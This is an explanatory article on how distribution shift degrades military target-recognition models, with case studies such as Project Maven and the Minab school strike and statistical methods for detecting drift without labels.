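# Adapting military AI systems to changing conditions and changing group proportions

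## What changes between a model's training data and the data it meets in the field?

Automatic target recognition is software that finds and classifies military objects in images, radar or sonar data. Most newer systems use machine learning. Developers collect thousands of examples instead of writing rules for what a tank looks like. People attach the correct answer (the label) to each example, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs mostly agree with the labels. The model tends to work well on images that resemble its examples. Images from the field may stop resembling them when an armed force moves the model to a new place, or when the model stays in the same place but the season changes, a sensor ages, the enemy switches vehicles, or civilians leave or return.

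In statistics, a distribution describes how often each kind of input and each label occurs. Distribution drift is a change over time in the data a deployed model receives, compared with its training data. War produces a good deal of drift. UNIDIR (2021), the United Nations institute for disarmament research, called conflict environments harsh, dynamic and adversarial, but autonomous systems need incoming data that match the data used to develop them. In *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a white paper for the campaign group Encode Justice, Colijn and Podar (2025) write that developers train a system for one environment, which changes more the longer the conflict lasts.

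### What a test score measures

The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) separates four datasets. Developers fit the model to the training data and tune its settings on validation data from the same population. Test data, which may also come from that population, are used to measure the finished model's performance. Testers also keep an independent test set, which the developers never receive and which includes some examples unlike the training data. Deployment data arrive in the field in whatever order events occur, and they have no labels, so nobody can score the model on them at the time. Researchers call this flow of data the test stream, even though it isn't used for testing. The source model is the model as it stood at the end of training and testing, before any adaptation in the field.

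Common practice is to hold back 10 to 30 percent of the collected data as the ordinary test set, according to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025). If all the data was collected in a desert, a randomly chosen test set will also contain only desert images. A score of "95% accurate" on that set is useful, but it shows how well the model handles new images from the same desert, not how well it would work elsewhere.

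Ordinary training assumes that training and test examples come independently from the same distribution, as Adhikarla, Zhang and colleagues (2023) explain in *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World*. It minimises the average error over the training examples, and that average carries over to the field only if the field data has the same make-up. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, call this the closed-world assumption. They say a safety claim holds only inside the "operational design domain", the stated set of conditions for which the designers vouch. They use a traffic-sign detector for European cars to show how inputs can fall outside the range a model handles safely. A Chinese sign is outside the domain. A rare European sign is inside it, but the training set has too few pictures of it. The model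 may also fail to cover another sign simply because of how the developers tuned the training.

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) concludes that the conditions of measurement are part of the claim, so anyone who extends the claim to new weather or new roads needs new evidence. The Pentagon's guidebook similarly treats a military model's quality as meaningful only relative to a mission. It recommends that whoever validates the data check that they match the mission both in how often categories occur and in which categories occur together. The second check is easy to forget, but a dataset can contain the right number of tanks and the right number of snow scenes without showing any tanks in snow.

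Even a field trial does not establish that a model will work in other conditions, because it tests the model in only one environment. Defence programmes grade technologies on a readiness scale from 1 to 9, and *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) points out that a model can reach level 7, a prototype working in an operational environment, and still fail on inputs outside its training distribution. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) illustrates the same problem with a civilian example, a search-and-rescue drone. The model trains on coastal scenes from one image collection, and a second collection of coastal scenes represents what the drone finds in use.

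### Four kinds of shift

Write x for an input, such as a picture or a radar return, and y for its correct label. P(x) is then how often each input occurs, and P(y) is the share of each class. P(y|x) is the probability of each label once the input is known, and P(x|y) describes what members of a class look like. All four refer to the world. None of them is the model's opinion. The joint distribution of inputs and labels splits in two ways:

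P(x, y) = P(y|x) · P(x) = P(x|y) · P(y)

In covariate shift, P(x) changes while P(y|x) stays the same. For example, snow may replace sand in the images, but the correct label for a tank is still "tank". If the training set held few or no images of tanks in snow, training did not determine how the model would respond to them. DataEval's *Distribution Shift*, a documentation page for a data-checking software library, gives the example of a vehicle detector trained mostly on clear daytime images and then used in heavy fog. Hodge and colleagues also list blurred cameras, sensor mounts that vibrate more as they wear, and a temperature module that uses Celsius while the rest of the system uses Fahrenheit. They add sampling bias, which is hard to avoid when some data are too dangerous or too expensive to collect.

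Label shift is a change in how common each class is, P(y), while the way each class looks, P(x|y), stays the same. For example, when an armoured column withdraws, the traffic on a road becomes mostly civilian again, but tanks and lorries look the same as before. A model trained on equal numbers of targets and non-targets will then report too many targets unless someone corrects for the change.

Concept drift is a change in P(y|x), meaning that the same input now has a different correct label. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) sets out the strict definition, which also holds P(x) fixed. Suppose an enemy begins to use the civilian trucks already on the road. The images look the same, but some of the trucks in them are now military. A sharper camera would not help much, because the difference may not be in the image. Colijn and Podar mention two further sources of concept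 drift, changes in military uniforms and changes in legal definitions. A new definition is the purest case. A new uniform is harder to categorize, because soldiers in clothing that was absent from the training set also amount to covariate shift.

Subpopulation shift needs one more piece of notation. A subpopulation is a recognisable group within the data, such as tanks in snow, damaged vehicles or civilians carrying tools. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, write the training distribution as a weighted mixture of such groups and the distribution in use as a mixture of the same groups with other weights:

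P_train = α₁P₁ + α₂P₂ + … and P_field = β₁P₁ + β₂P₂ + …

Each numbered P is the distribution within one group, which doesn't change between training and the field. The weights α and β are the groups' proportions in the two sets of data, and they sum to one in each set. Subpopulation shift is a change in these proportions, as when tanks in snow make up 2% of the training data and 40% of the winter's sightings. A group with a training weight of zero is absent from training.

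Yang and colleagues distinguish four basic forms of change, illustrated here with military examples. A class may be scarce in training, such as rocket launchers. An attribute may be scarce, such as darkness, or missing altogether, such as snow. An attribute may also be correlated with a class in training but not in the field. If nearly every tank in the training images stands on sand and nearly every lorry on tarmac, the model can score well on those images by classifying the ground.

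A model can lose much of its accuracy when it meets groups that were missing from its training data. In an early experiment, Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry (2020), in *BREEDS*, merged the fine categories of ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs, into broad ones, then put different members of each broad category in the training and test sets. A model might learn "dog" from poodles and terriers and then be tested on Dalmatians. Accuracy fell by more than 30% in most cases. People lost very little accuracy on a similar task, but theirs was easier because they chose between two categories at a time. Retraining the model's last layer on the new groups recovered only part of the loss.

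### Why the types arrive together

In the field, the types of shift overlap, even though each is defined as changing one thing and holding the rest fixed. Some of this overlap follows from arithmetic. When the share of tanks falls, pictures of tanks become rarer, so label shift changes P(x) as well, and anyone who monitors only the pictures will detect a change in the inputs without knowing which kind it is. Label shift can also change P(y|x). A blurred shape that was a tank half the time in training is nearly always a lorry once the tanks have gone. When a picture is sharp enough to leave no doubt, the correct label stays the same whatever the proportions, so covariate shift and label shift describe the same event equally well. The two descriptions differ only when the sensor leaves room for doubt, which it often does in military imagery.

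A change in group proportions can also change class proportions. Adhikarla and colleagues express a label's overall share as a sum over attributes, multiplying the label's share within each attribute by how common that attribute is. Suppose half the vehicles near a front line are military, but only 2% of those in the towns behind it are. If 80% of a drone's sightings come from near the front, about 40% of the vehicles it sights will be military. If only 20% come from there, the figure drops to about 12%, even though the mix of vehicles in each area hasn't changed.

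Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, describe a classifier that tells waterbirds from landbirds by the water or land behind them, because its training set held very few waterbirds on land. This shortcut becomes harmful when the mix of birds and backgrounds changes. Liu, Tang and colleagues define a change in group proportions as one that leaves P(y|x) unchanged, which makes it a special case of covariate shift. Yang and colleagues let the label itself define a group, so their definition also includes label shift, which makes it more useful for war. Six of the twelve datasets they examined show more than one basic form of subpopulation shift at once. DataEval's documentation describes real shifts as often combining covariate shift, label shift and concept drift.

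A winter offensive would change the data in several ways at once. Snow covers the ground, armour makes up more of the traffic, wrecks accumulate beside the road, and one side starts moving ammunition in requisitioned bread vans. Distinguishing the types of shift is still useful, because every remedy depends on something having stayed fixed and fails if it has changed.

### A changed mix with an unchanged model

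Suppose a detector finds 90% of military vehicles and wrongly flags 5% of other objects. The first figure is its recall, in the terms of the Department of Defense's manual. The manual's other measure, precision, is the share of alarms that are right. If a fraction π of all objects are military, then

precision = 0.90π / (0.90π + 0.05(1 − π))

For 10,000 objects the counts come out as follows.

| Military share | Correct alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right | Overall accuracy |
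|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 4,500 | 250 | 95% | 92.5% |
| 1 in 10 | 900 | 450 | 67% | 94.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 90 | 495 | 15% | 95% |

In every row, the detector finds nine in ten military vehicles and has the same error rate on other objects. Only the proportion of other objects changes, and as it rises, more of the alarms are false. Nearly every alarm is correct in the first setting, but five out of six are false in the last. Overall accuracy still rises slightly, so accuracy alone is a poor way to monitor a detector. When only one object in a hundred is a military vehicle, a device that never raised an alarm would be 99% accurate.

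The calculation assumes pure label shift, so the 90% and the 5% stay the same after the move. A real move to a new theatre would probably change them too. The proportions in the training set also affect the model itself. The guidebook warns of "giraffing", in which a model detects giraffes in pictures that contain none because its training set had too many pictures with giraffes and too few without.

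As a second example, suppose a model is 95% accurate on group A, vehicles in the open, and 60% accurate on group B, vehicles under camouflage nets. If 90% of cases come from A and 10% from B, overall accuracy is 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 60 = 91.5%. If the enemy starts using more nets and the mix becomes 20/80, overall accuracy falls to 0.2 × 95 + 0.8 × 60 = 67%. Each shift of ten percentage points from A to B lowers overall accuracy by 3.5 points. The worst possible mix is all B, at 60%, because an average cannot be lower than its lowest component. That is why researchers report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the subpopulation where the model does worst. If the accuracy within each group holds, overall accuracy cannot fall below this figure when the proportions of those groups change, but it can if cases come from a group that nobody measured.

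In both examples, every parameter is the same on the bad day as on the good one, though a unit whose alarms become unreliable will naturally suspect the software. If two versions of the software give different results on the same stored, labelled images, the model has changed. If accuracy within each group holds and only the total moves, the mix of groups has changed. If accuracy within a group falls although nobody has changed the model, the conditions inside that group have shifted. The type of shift also depends on how finely one divides the groups. A bad week in the snow is covariate shift if "tanks" is a single group, but subpopulation shift if tanks in sand and tanks in snow are separate groups.

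### Four possible responses

*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) describes how a person usually handles each kind of shift today, by watching a dashboard for unfamiliar inputs, retraining the model when the class proportions change, or noticing a pattern in the errors. Only some remedies alter the model, a distinction that matters to whoever approved it. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) warns that a system that learns after deployment, whether continuously or through periodic retraining, needs monitoring, repeated testing and careful version control.

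Preparing beforehand means choosing training data and a training method so that the source model works in the conditions and on the groups it is likely to encounter, including rare ones. Correcting the outputs means adjusting the model's probabilities or alarm threshold to the new class proportions without changing its parameters. Adapting during use, or test-time adaptation, changes the model or its outputs using only the unlabelled test stream. Retraining means collecting and labelling new examples from the field, then producing a new version of the model that testers examine before it replaces the old one.

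## How badly have military systems failed when conditions changed?

Armed forces rarely publish accuracy figures for their recognition models, so there is little public evidence of how well the models work in new conditions. Most of it comes from one journalist's account of one American programme, a general's remarks about one experiment, and comments from drone makers in Ukraine. In these accounts, models that worked tolerably in one setting were right 30% of the time or less in another. Outsiders cannot check these figures, because none was published with the test images, the list of classes or the scoring rule.

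### Project Maven outside the desert

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to run machine learning on drone video, because its drones recorded far more than its analysts could watch. The name now covers both a software platform and separate recognition models, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from CSIS, a Washington research institute. The platform, Maven Smart System, was built by the data company Palantir and puts maps, sensor feeds and strike planning on one screen. The models' detections appear there as yellow boxes around possible targets. Snow and unfamiliar vehicles cause errors in the models, and the platform displays incorrect boxes the same way as correct ones.

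Most of what outsiders know about the models' accuracy comes from Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter whose book *Project Maven* (2026) draws on hundreds of interviews. The models were first used in the field in Somalia at the end of 2017. Kraus (2026), reviewing the book in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, writes that special operators there found the software useless and disconnected it. It later helped somewhat, and during one live raid a model detected a person hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed. Even so, more than half of the software's detections were wrong, so its accuracy was already far from perfect before the later collapses.

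Manson told The Wire China, a news magazine, that the models eventually became good enough in desert conditions. She gave no figure for "good enough", so nobody can calculate how far accuracy fell afterwards. When the US military used the models in the Philippines, accuracy dropped to 30% or lower. The background there was mostly green, which is covariate shift, and the objects were also different, with unfamiliar ones forming subpopulations with a training weight of zero. Adapting the models to both changes would require photographs of familiar vehicles against vegetation as well as pictures of the local objects. Testing the models on familiar vehicles against green ground would have shown how much of the loss came from the background alone, but no such result is public.

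Manson said that models trained in the desert or the Philippines quickly failed in Ukraine in 2022. They could not recognise objects in snow. They also had trouble recognising tanks and could not tell an intact tank from one with its turret blown off, so they were unsuitable for battle damage assessment, which means working out whether a strike has succeeded. Commanders who mistake a wreck for a working tank may fire at it again or overestimate how much armour the enemy has left.

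A model that mistakes wrecks for working tanks also makes more errors as a war goes on, even if the model stays the same. Suppose it labels everything tank-shaped as a working tank, and a sector holds 100 working tanks and 10 wrecks. The model is right about 100 of the 110 objects, or 91%. If a month of fighting turns 40 of the working tanks into wrecks, the model is right about 60 of the 110, or 55%.

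Mark Munsell of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which took over much of Maven in 2023, has confirmed on the record the gap in training data behind this failure. Albon, a reporter for the defence publication C4ISRNET, quoted him as saying that the agency had not typically trained its models on destroyed equipment and had begun to do so because of the war in Ukraine. The failure on wrecks is therefore better supported than the failure in the Philippines, for which Manson is the only source.

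### How far retraining helped

According to Manson, the Americans responded in Ukraine by bringing satellites over and gathering new images, including some of the Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv. They then had the suppliers retrain their models. Detection scores that had fallen to between 10% and 30% "started to come back up". Manson said this took time, but she did not say how many weeks or how high the scores rose.

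According to Kraus, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps had got past some early technical difficulties by May 2022, about three months after the invasion, and was frequently passing "points of interest", meaning possible targets, to the Ukrainians. On some days it passed 70 with Maven's help, and on the busiest day 267. These numbers suggest that the system as a whole had become useful, but they do not measure the models' accuracy, because staff could check detections before sending them on and the platform drew on many sources besides the recognition models. The snow had also melted by May, so some of the improvement may have come from the weather.

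Retraining also depends on people labelling the new images correctly, and Maven struggled with this from the start. Its first labellers were volunteers from the armed services. Their work was inconsistent, and they sometimes scrawled expletives on the images out of frustration. Several commercial firms then did the labelling, with mixed results. According to Manson, the geospatial agency now has a $700 million contract for labelling alone and still has problems with the work.

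The military tried to collect data in advance for a possible war over Taiwan. In 2023 it began a large effort to gather images of Chinese vessels, and it has since shown the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff a model that can recognise a Chinese destroyer. But Manson reports that accuracy is "not where anyone would want it to be". Some of the boats that carry the models have only one camera, and a drop of ocean spray on the lens can interrupt tracking. Collecting more images of destroyers would do little to fix this, although a second camera would help.

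The best-known comparison between Maven and human analysts comes from *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), carried by Air Force Times. It reports that Maven identifies objects correctly about 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts, and less than 30% of the time in bad weather or poor visibility. Livingstone attributes the figures to Pentagon data in a 2024 Bloomberg report. Manson covers the same subject for Bloomberg, so her account and these figures may not be independent. Livingstone gives no figure for analysts in bad weather, when they also see less, so we can't tell whether the gap between software and analyst widens or narrows.

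The 60%, like any overall accuracy, also depends on the mix of conditions in the test, so a commander who expects 60% in January is assuming that January will have the same mix. If a fifth of the test images came from bad conditions and the models got 30% of those right, they scored 67.5% on the rest. In a winter month when three-fifths of the images come from bad conditions, the same models would score 45%. The one-fifth is an assumption, because the real share is not public.

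It is also unclear what these percentages measure. Manson refers to "accuracy" in the Philippines and "detection scores" in Ukraine. If 30% is recall, the models missed 70% of the objects they should have found, and troops who relied on them would not have seen most of the enemy. If it is precision, 70% of the objects the models marked were wrong, which wastes analysts' time and endangers anyone marked by mistake. Manson says the Maven team found accuracy hard to test, partly because it had no baseline for human performance in the early years.

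Kraus notes that leaders of military projects usually try to control what outsiders learn, and that Manson may sometimes have received a curated view. That view would probably flatter the programme, so her reports of failure deserve somewhat more trust than her reports of recovery. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, argues that there is no evidence that Maven made targeting more accurate or reduced harm. The programme has been exempt from freedom-of-information requests for years, so a lack of public evidence is to be expected and does not prove that retraining failed, but it does mean that the claim of recovery rests on interviews.

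### The Air Force experiment

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior intelligence officer in the US Air Force, described a test of an experimental target recognition program. Defense One reported his remarks in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The program performed well on data from a sensor that was looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. It then received data from a different sensor, which was looking for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said it was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time", while its own confidence was 90%.

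Livingstone later wrote that the 25% result came from "real conditions", but the original article describes a test of a program that was not in service. The sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so it is unclear which of them caused the poor result. Simpson also did not give the number of images, so the reliability of the 25% figure is unknown.

Simpson blamed the training data. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy pilot also cited in the article, calls an algorithm "brittle" when it cannot cope outside a narrow set of assumptions. She traces brittleness to training sets with too much imagery from one vantage point and too little from others. Developers of driverless cars can film more pedestrians, but an air force may have a lot of overhead imagery and very little of any other kind, and it can't walk up to a Russian or Chinese missile launcher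 and photograph it from every side. Researchers increasingly fill such gaps with synthetic images generated from real data.

Simpson was right to worry more about the 90% confidence than the 25% accuracy. A recognition model usually attaches a confidence score to each answer, which is supposed to estimate the chance that the answer is correct. The scores are well calibrated if answers scored at 90% are right nine times in ten. People and other software use the scores to decide what to do next, so wrong scores lead to bad decisions that a weak model with well-calibrated scores would not cause.

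Suppose a headquarters forwards any detection scored above 80% and sends the rest to an analyst. The model produces 100 detections, of which 25 are real missiles. If it scores each of them at 25%, all 100 go to the analyst, who spends an afternoon finding the 25 missiles and discarding the rest. If it scores each at 90%, the headquarters forwards all 100, including the same 75 false detections, without an analyst checking any of them.

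The error also spreads when staff combine the score with other evidence. A 90% chance means odds of 9 to 1 in favour of a missile, while a 25% chance means odds of 1 to 3. An intercepted radio message that doubles the odds would raise a true 25% chance to 40% (odds of 2 to 3), which is still a reason to keep looking. If staff start from the false 90%, the same message raises the chance to 95% (odds of 18 to 1), and the two sources appear to confirm each other.

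Human review offers less protection than one might hope. Kraus quotes an officer who described agreeing with Maven's detections in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." A reviewer working that fast relies heavily on the software to be right, or at least to show when a detection is uncertain.

A model with bad confidence scores can sometimes be easier to repair than one that cannot detect the target. If the Air Force program's correct answers had slightly higher scores than its wrong ones, engineers could rescale the scores and set a sensible threshold. It is unclear from Simpson's published remarks whether they did. Even if they did, rescaling would require labelled examples from the new sensor, which units in the field tend to lack.

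### Camouflage in Ukraine

Ihor Matviyuk directs Aero Center, whose semi-autonomous drones are used at the front in Ukraine. Livingstone quotes him as saying that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets, not more", because the targets are all still camouflaged. He considers it effective in massive offensive operations, where vehicles move in the open. His estimate comes from experience with one company's products rather than a controlled trial, but a manufacturer has little commercial reason to understate what its drones can do, which lends the estimate some weight.

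Moving between Matviyuk's two situations is a subpopulation shift that the enemy controls. When an attack stalls, the vehicles go back under nets and trees, and a drone that did well the week before finds less than half of them. Retraining on pictures of nets might help, but some of the loss would remain, because a well-hidden vehicle leaves little in the image for a model to learn from.

Aero Center and every other Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Livingstone leave the final decision to strike to a human operator. Matviyuk says this is to keep civilians from being hit. The practice guards against false detections but not against missed vehicles, because the operator reviews only what the software detects.

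### The Minab school: an outdated record

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war between the United States and Iran, American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. The local prosecutor's final count was 156 dead, 120 of them pupils; UN and Iranian officials had earlier put the toll at 168 or more. Reporting since then points to a fault other than AI mistaking the school for a military building, a possibility many people had raised because Maven Smart System helped plan the campaign.

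The school was once inside a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Amnesty International (2026) found from satellite imagery that a wall separating the two was built between 2013 and 2016, and its imagery from December 2025 shows people in front of the walled-off school. The American target database was never updated to reflect the change. Human Rights Watch (2026), in *Iran*, cites a New York Times report of 11 March that a military investigation had preliminarily found the United States responsible and had traced the strike to outdated targeting data.

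An American analyst had noticed the change and flagged the site in 2019, but in a digital tool with no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises reporting by the Los Angeles Times. That database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the entry.

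A better-adapted recognition model would not by itself have prevented the strike at Minab, because the fault lay in a stored record rather than in a model's handling of unfamiliar images. The case resembles concept drift in that the correct label for one set of coordinates changed from "military" to "school", but retraining a model changes how it labels new images and does not correct an old database entry. For a model to have helped, someone would have had to run it on a current image of the building and then enter any disagreement in the target database. The analyst's 2019 note was equivalent to a correct detection, but nobody corrected the record.

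Software could still have helped by checking for outdated target records. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that an automatic check of targets against public services such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for a person to examine. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* makes a similar point, that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target without comparing old and new satellite photographs. Checking whether a record is current is a different task from recognising tanks in snow.

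Later findings complicate the claim that AI was not to blame. Torpey (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, relays a Bloomberg investigation in which officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review listed overreliance on AI among several preventable failures. *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a report by the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV on the same American coverage, adds that some staff at US Central Command, which ran the operation, had expected Maven Smart System to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in it. If both accounts are accurate, each side assumed that the other was checking the data. That would be a failure in how people used the platform, and it could have happened even if every recognition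 model worked as designed.

A UN fact-finding mission reached a harsher legal conclusion in September 2026. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, and it rejected the idea that missiles meant for the base next door had hit the school by accident (Anzalone, 2026, *UN Report*). That rejection fits the explanation that the missiles were aimed at the school itself because an outdated database record listed it as military. The US State Department said it did not consider the report credible. *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* (Rona, 2026) argues from a lawyer's standpoint that the mission could have said more to make its case convincing.

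The New York Times (2026) reported in March that investigators looked into whether AI models or data tools were at fault, but no official account states whether Maven or the language model connected to it ever proposed the building as a target. It is unclear whether anyone requested target vetting, an optional check on the intelligence behind a target. In July, CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) cited three sources who said that military leaders had still not ordered the standard intelligence review. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), a partisan article that relays Bloomberg's reporting, adds that advisers to the defence secretary told staff to hold the Pentagon's own report until after 3 November at the earliest. The report did not appear to have been released by early December. Without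 it, "overreliance on AI" could mean that a planner skipped a check because the system's output looked authoritative, or that the platform ranked a school as a target and nobody looked at a recent photograph.

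## How can drift be detected when nobody labels the new data?

In the 2021 Air Force test, the program was about 25% accurate and 90% confident, and General Simpson knew this only because someone had the correct answers. A unit in the field usually doesn't have them, but it can still compare the new images, or the model's responses to them, with those from conditions in which testers measured the model's accuracy. A drift monitor is software that repeats this comparison as data arrive and raises an alarm when the difference is too large to be due to chance.

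Such an alarm does not establish that the model has become less accurate. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) separates two hypotheses: that the data have the same distribution as before, and that accuracy has fallen by no more than some tolerance. Unlabelled data can test the first, but testing the second requires labels or an assumption that substitutes for them. Medicine has the same difficulty, and the paper cites a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US regulator had a plan for monitoring after release.

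### How a monitor compares old and new data

Engineers first choose a reference sample, a few hundred or a few thousand inputs that represent normal conditions. The detectors in the DataEval library use training data for this. Held-back test images are often safer, because a model tends to give higher confidence scores to images it was trained on, so a monitor that compares those scores could flag any new image as drift even when conditions are normal.

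The monitor then reduces each input to a manageable set of numbers. Two photographs of the same road differ in nearly every pixel, so comparing raw pixels helps little. One number may be enough, such as average brightness or the model's confidence. More often, engineers use an embedding, the list of perhaps several hundred numbers that a neural network computes before it produces its answer.

Next, the monitor compares the reference numbers with those from a recent window, say the last 500 images. For a single number, the standard comparison is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic:

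KS = max over x of |F(x) − F_ref(x)|

F(x) is the share of recent values at or below x, and F_ref(x) is the same share in the reference sample. Suppose 30% of the reference images have a brightness of 100 or less, and 75% of recent images do after a week of low cloud. If no other brightness gives a larger gap, KS is 0.45. With 100 images on each side, chance alone produces a KS above about 0.19 one time in twenty, so 0.45 is strong evidence of a change.

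DataEval recommends this test for shifts in the bulk of the data and other tests for other kinds of change. The Cramér-von Mises test adds up the squared differences between the old and new cumulative distributions over the whole range, which makes it suitable for detecting the slow aging of a sensor. The Anderson-Darling test gives more weight to the extremes, where rare targets and unusual weather appear, but it may also react to noise there that doesn't harm the model.

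An embedding of 500 numbers would need 500 such tests. At a 5% false-alarm rate, about 25 of them would flag drift when nothing had changed, so the monitor has to demand much stronger evidence from each. Separate tests also miss changes in how the numbers relate to one another, such as noise that starts to affect several sensor channels together. Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, compares whole embeddings at once. Cobb and Van Looveren (2022), in *Context-Aware Drift Detection*, give the usual estimate, which in simplified notation is

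MMD² = average k(r, r′) + average k(s, s′) − 2 × average k(r, s)

Here r and r′ are embeddings from the reference sample, s and s′ are recent ones, and k is a measure of similarity. A common choice is k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2σ²), which equals 1 for identical embeddings and approaches 0 as they move apart. The engineer sets σ, which controls the distance over which similarity fades. If the average similarity is 0.6 within each sample and 0.6 between them, MMD² is 0.6 + 0.6 − 1.2 = 0. If the similarity between the samples drops to 0.2, MMD² rises to 0.8.

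To test whether a value is surprising, the software pools the two samples, shuffles them into two new groups many times, and recalculates the value each time. If only 20 of 1,000 shuffles give a value as large as the real one, the p-value is about 2%. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the sample size, which can be a burden for a small computer on a drone.

The last step is setting the alarm threshold, and a fixed p-value is a poor guide when there is a lot of data. With 10,000 images on each side, a KS gap of 0.02 is statistically significant, though it may make no difference to the model. One of DataEval's detectors therefore counts any batch of more than 75 images as if it had 75. Engineers can set a better threshold by testing how much drift the model can tolerate. For example, they can add increasing amounts of artificial fog to labelled images, record the monitor's score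 and the model's accuracy at each step, and set the alarm where accuracy becomes unacceptable. The Software Engineering Institute (SEI), a defence-funded centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has a toolset called Portend that simulates drift for this purpose. In *Using Drift Planning to Improve Safety of Visual Navigation*, Hansen, Echeverria and Pons used Portend to tune a monitor for drones that navigate by camera, and the monitor detected when drift had pushed performance below a set level. The usefulness of a threshold set this way still depends on whether the simulated drift resembles real drift.

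Comparing inputs cannot detect pure concept drift. When an enemy takes over civilian trucks already on the road, the correct label for the trucks changes but the images do not, so none of the tests described so far will detect the drift.

### Checking continuously without constant false alarms

If a monitor runs a test every hour on fresh data, and each run has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in a day is 1 − 0.95²⁴, or 71%. Operators who get a false alarm most days soon learn to ignore the monitor.

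Sequential tests control the chance of a false alarm over the whole period of use. One kind works like a running bet that the data have changed. The monitor uses a score whose median in the reference sample is known, and starts a total at 1. It multiplies the total by 1.2 each time a new image scores above the median and by 0.8 each time one scores below it. Without drift, both outcomes are equally likely, so the average multiplier is 1 and the total has no tendency to grow. A theorem called Ville's inequality limits the chance that the total ever reaches 20 to one in twenty, however long the monitor runs and however often anyone checks it. If drift puts 80% of images above the median, the total typically reaches 20 after about 30 images.

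Dolin and colleagues recommend statistics of this family, called e-values, for deployments that run many monitors at once. They also mention the older CUSUM chart, which medical researchers have used to track changes in inputs. It adds up small deviations and raises an alarm when the sum passes a threshold, so it can catch a slow trend that no single batch reveals. Designers usually tune it for a tolerable average time between false alarms, which is a weaker guarantee than a limit on the probability of ever having one.

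These guarantees depend on the images being sampled independently. If a drone circles one odd-looking lorry for 40 frames, the running bet is updated as if there were 40 pieces of evidence when there is really one. Taking one image per object, or spacing the frames out, reduces the problem. Cobb and Van Looveren regard non-independent data as the norm in deployed systems, and video from a moving aircraft is a fairly extreme case.

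### Estimating accuracy from the model's confidence

A commander would rather know the model's accuracy than its MMD. If the model's confidence scores are well calibrated, their average estimates its accuracy without any labels. For example, if a thousand detections have an average confidence of 82%, about 820 of them should be correct.

A related method tracks the model's uncertainty, measured by entropy. For class probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. With two classes and natural logarithms, a 50/50 answer has an entropy of 0.69 and a 99/1 answer has an entropy of 0.06. The monitor uses a KS test to compare the entropies of recent and reference answers, and raises an alarm when the recent answers are less certain. DataEval notes that, unlike comparing images, this method will not raise an alarm over a change in lighting that does not affect the model.

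Both methods fail when the model is confidently wrong. In the Air Force test, averaging the confidence scores would have greatly overestimated accuracy, and an entropy monitor would probably have detected nothing unusual. Better uncertainty methods may not solve this, as Doak and Darling explain in *Preliminary Results for Using Uncertainty and Out-of-distribution Detection to Identify Unreliable Predictions*, a report from Sandia National Laboratories. Most of these methods also learn from data, so they have the same gaps in knowledge as the model they are supposed to check. For example, a model trained without overhead images of missile launchers has had no chance to learn to give them low confidence scores.

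Confidence is therefore more informative about mild changes, where the new data contain more of the kinds of cases on which the model already had low confidence, than about a move to a new theatre. A fall in confidence is worth investigating, but steady confidence is weak evidence that the model still performs well.

### Single inputs unlike the training data

A batch of 1,000 images can pass every drift test and still contain five pictures of a launcher that was absent from the model's training data. Out-of-distribution detection examines inputs one at a time and flags those unlike the training data. The boundary between inputs that are in and out of distribution is hard to define. SEI's *Out of Distribution Detection* points out that "zero probability in training" doesn't work as a definition, because common statistical distributions give every value some probability, including a tank speed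 of 200 mph.

SEI describes three approaches. Engineers can model the data alone and flag improbable inputs, which works well on simple tables but less well on images. They can train a model that can output "I don't know", or several models whose disagreement signals doubt, but these need computing power that front-line devices may lack. They can also add a check to an existing model, such as a minimum confidence, which needs little computing power but has the weakness described earlier.

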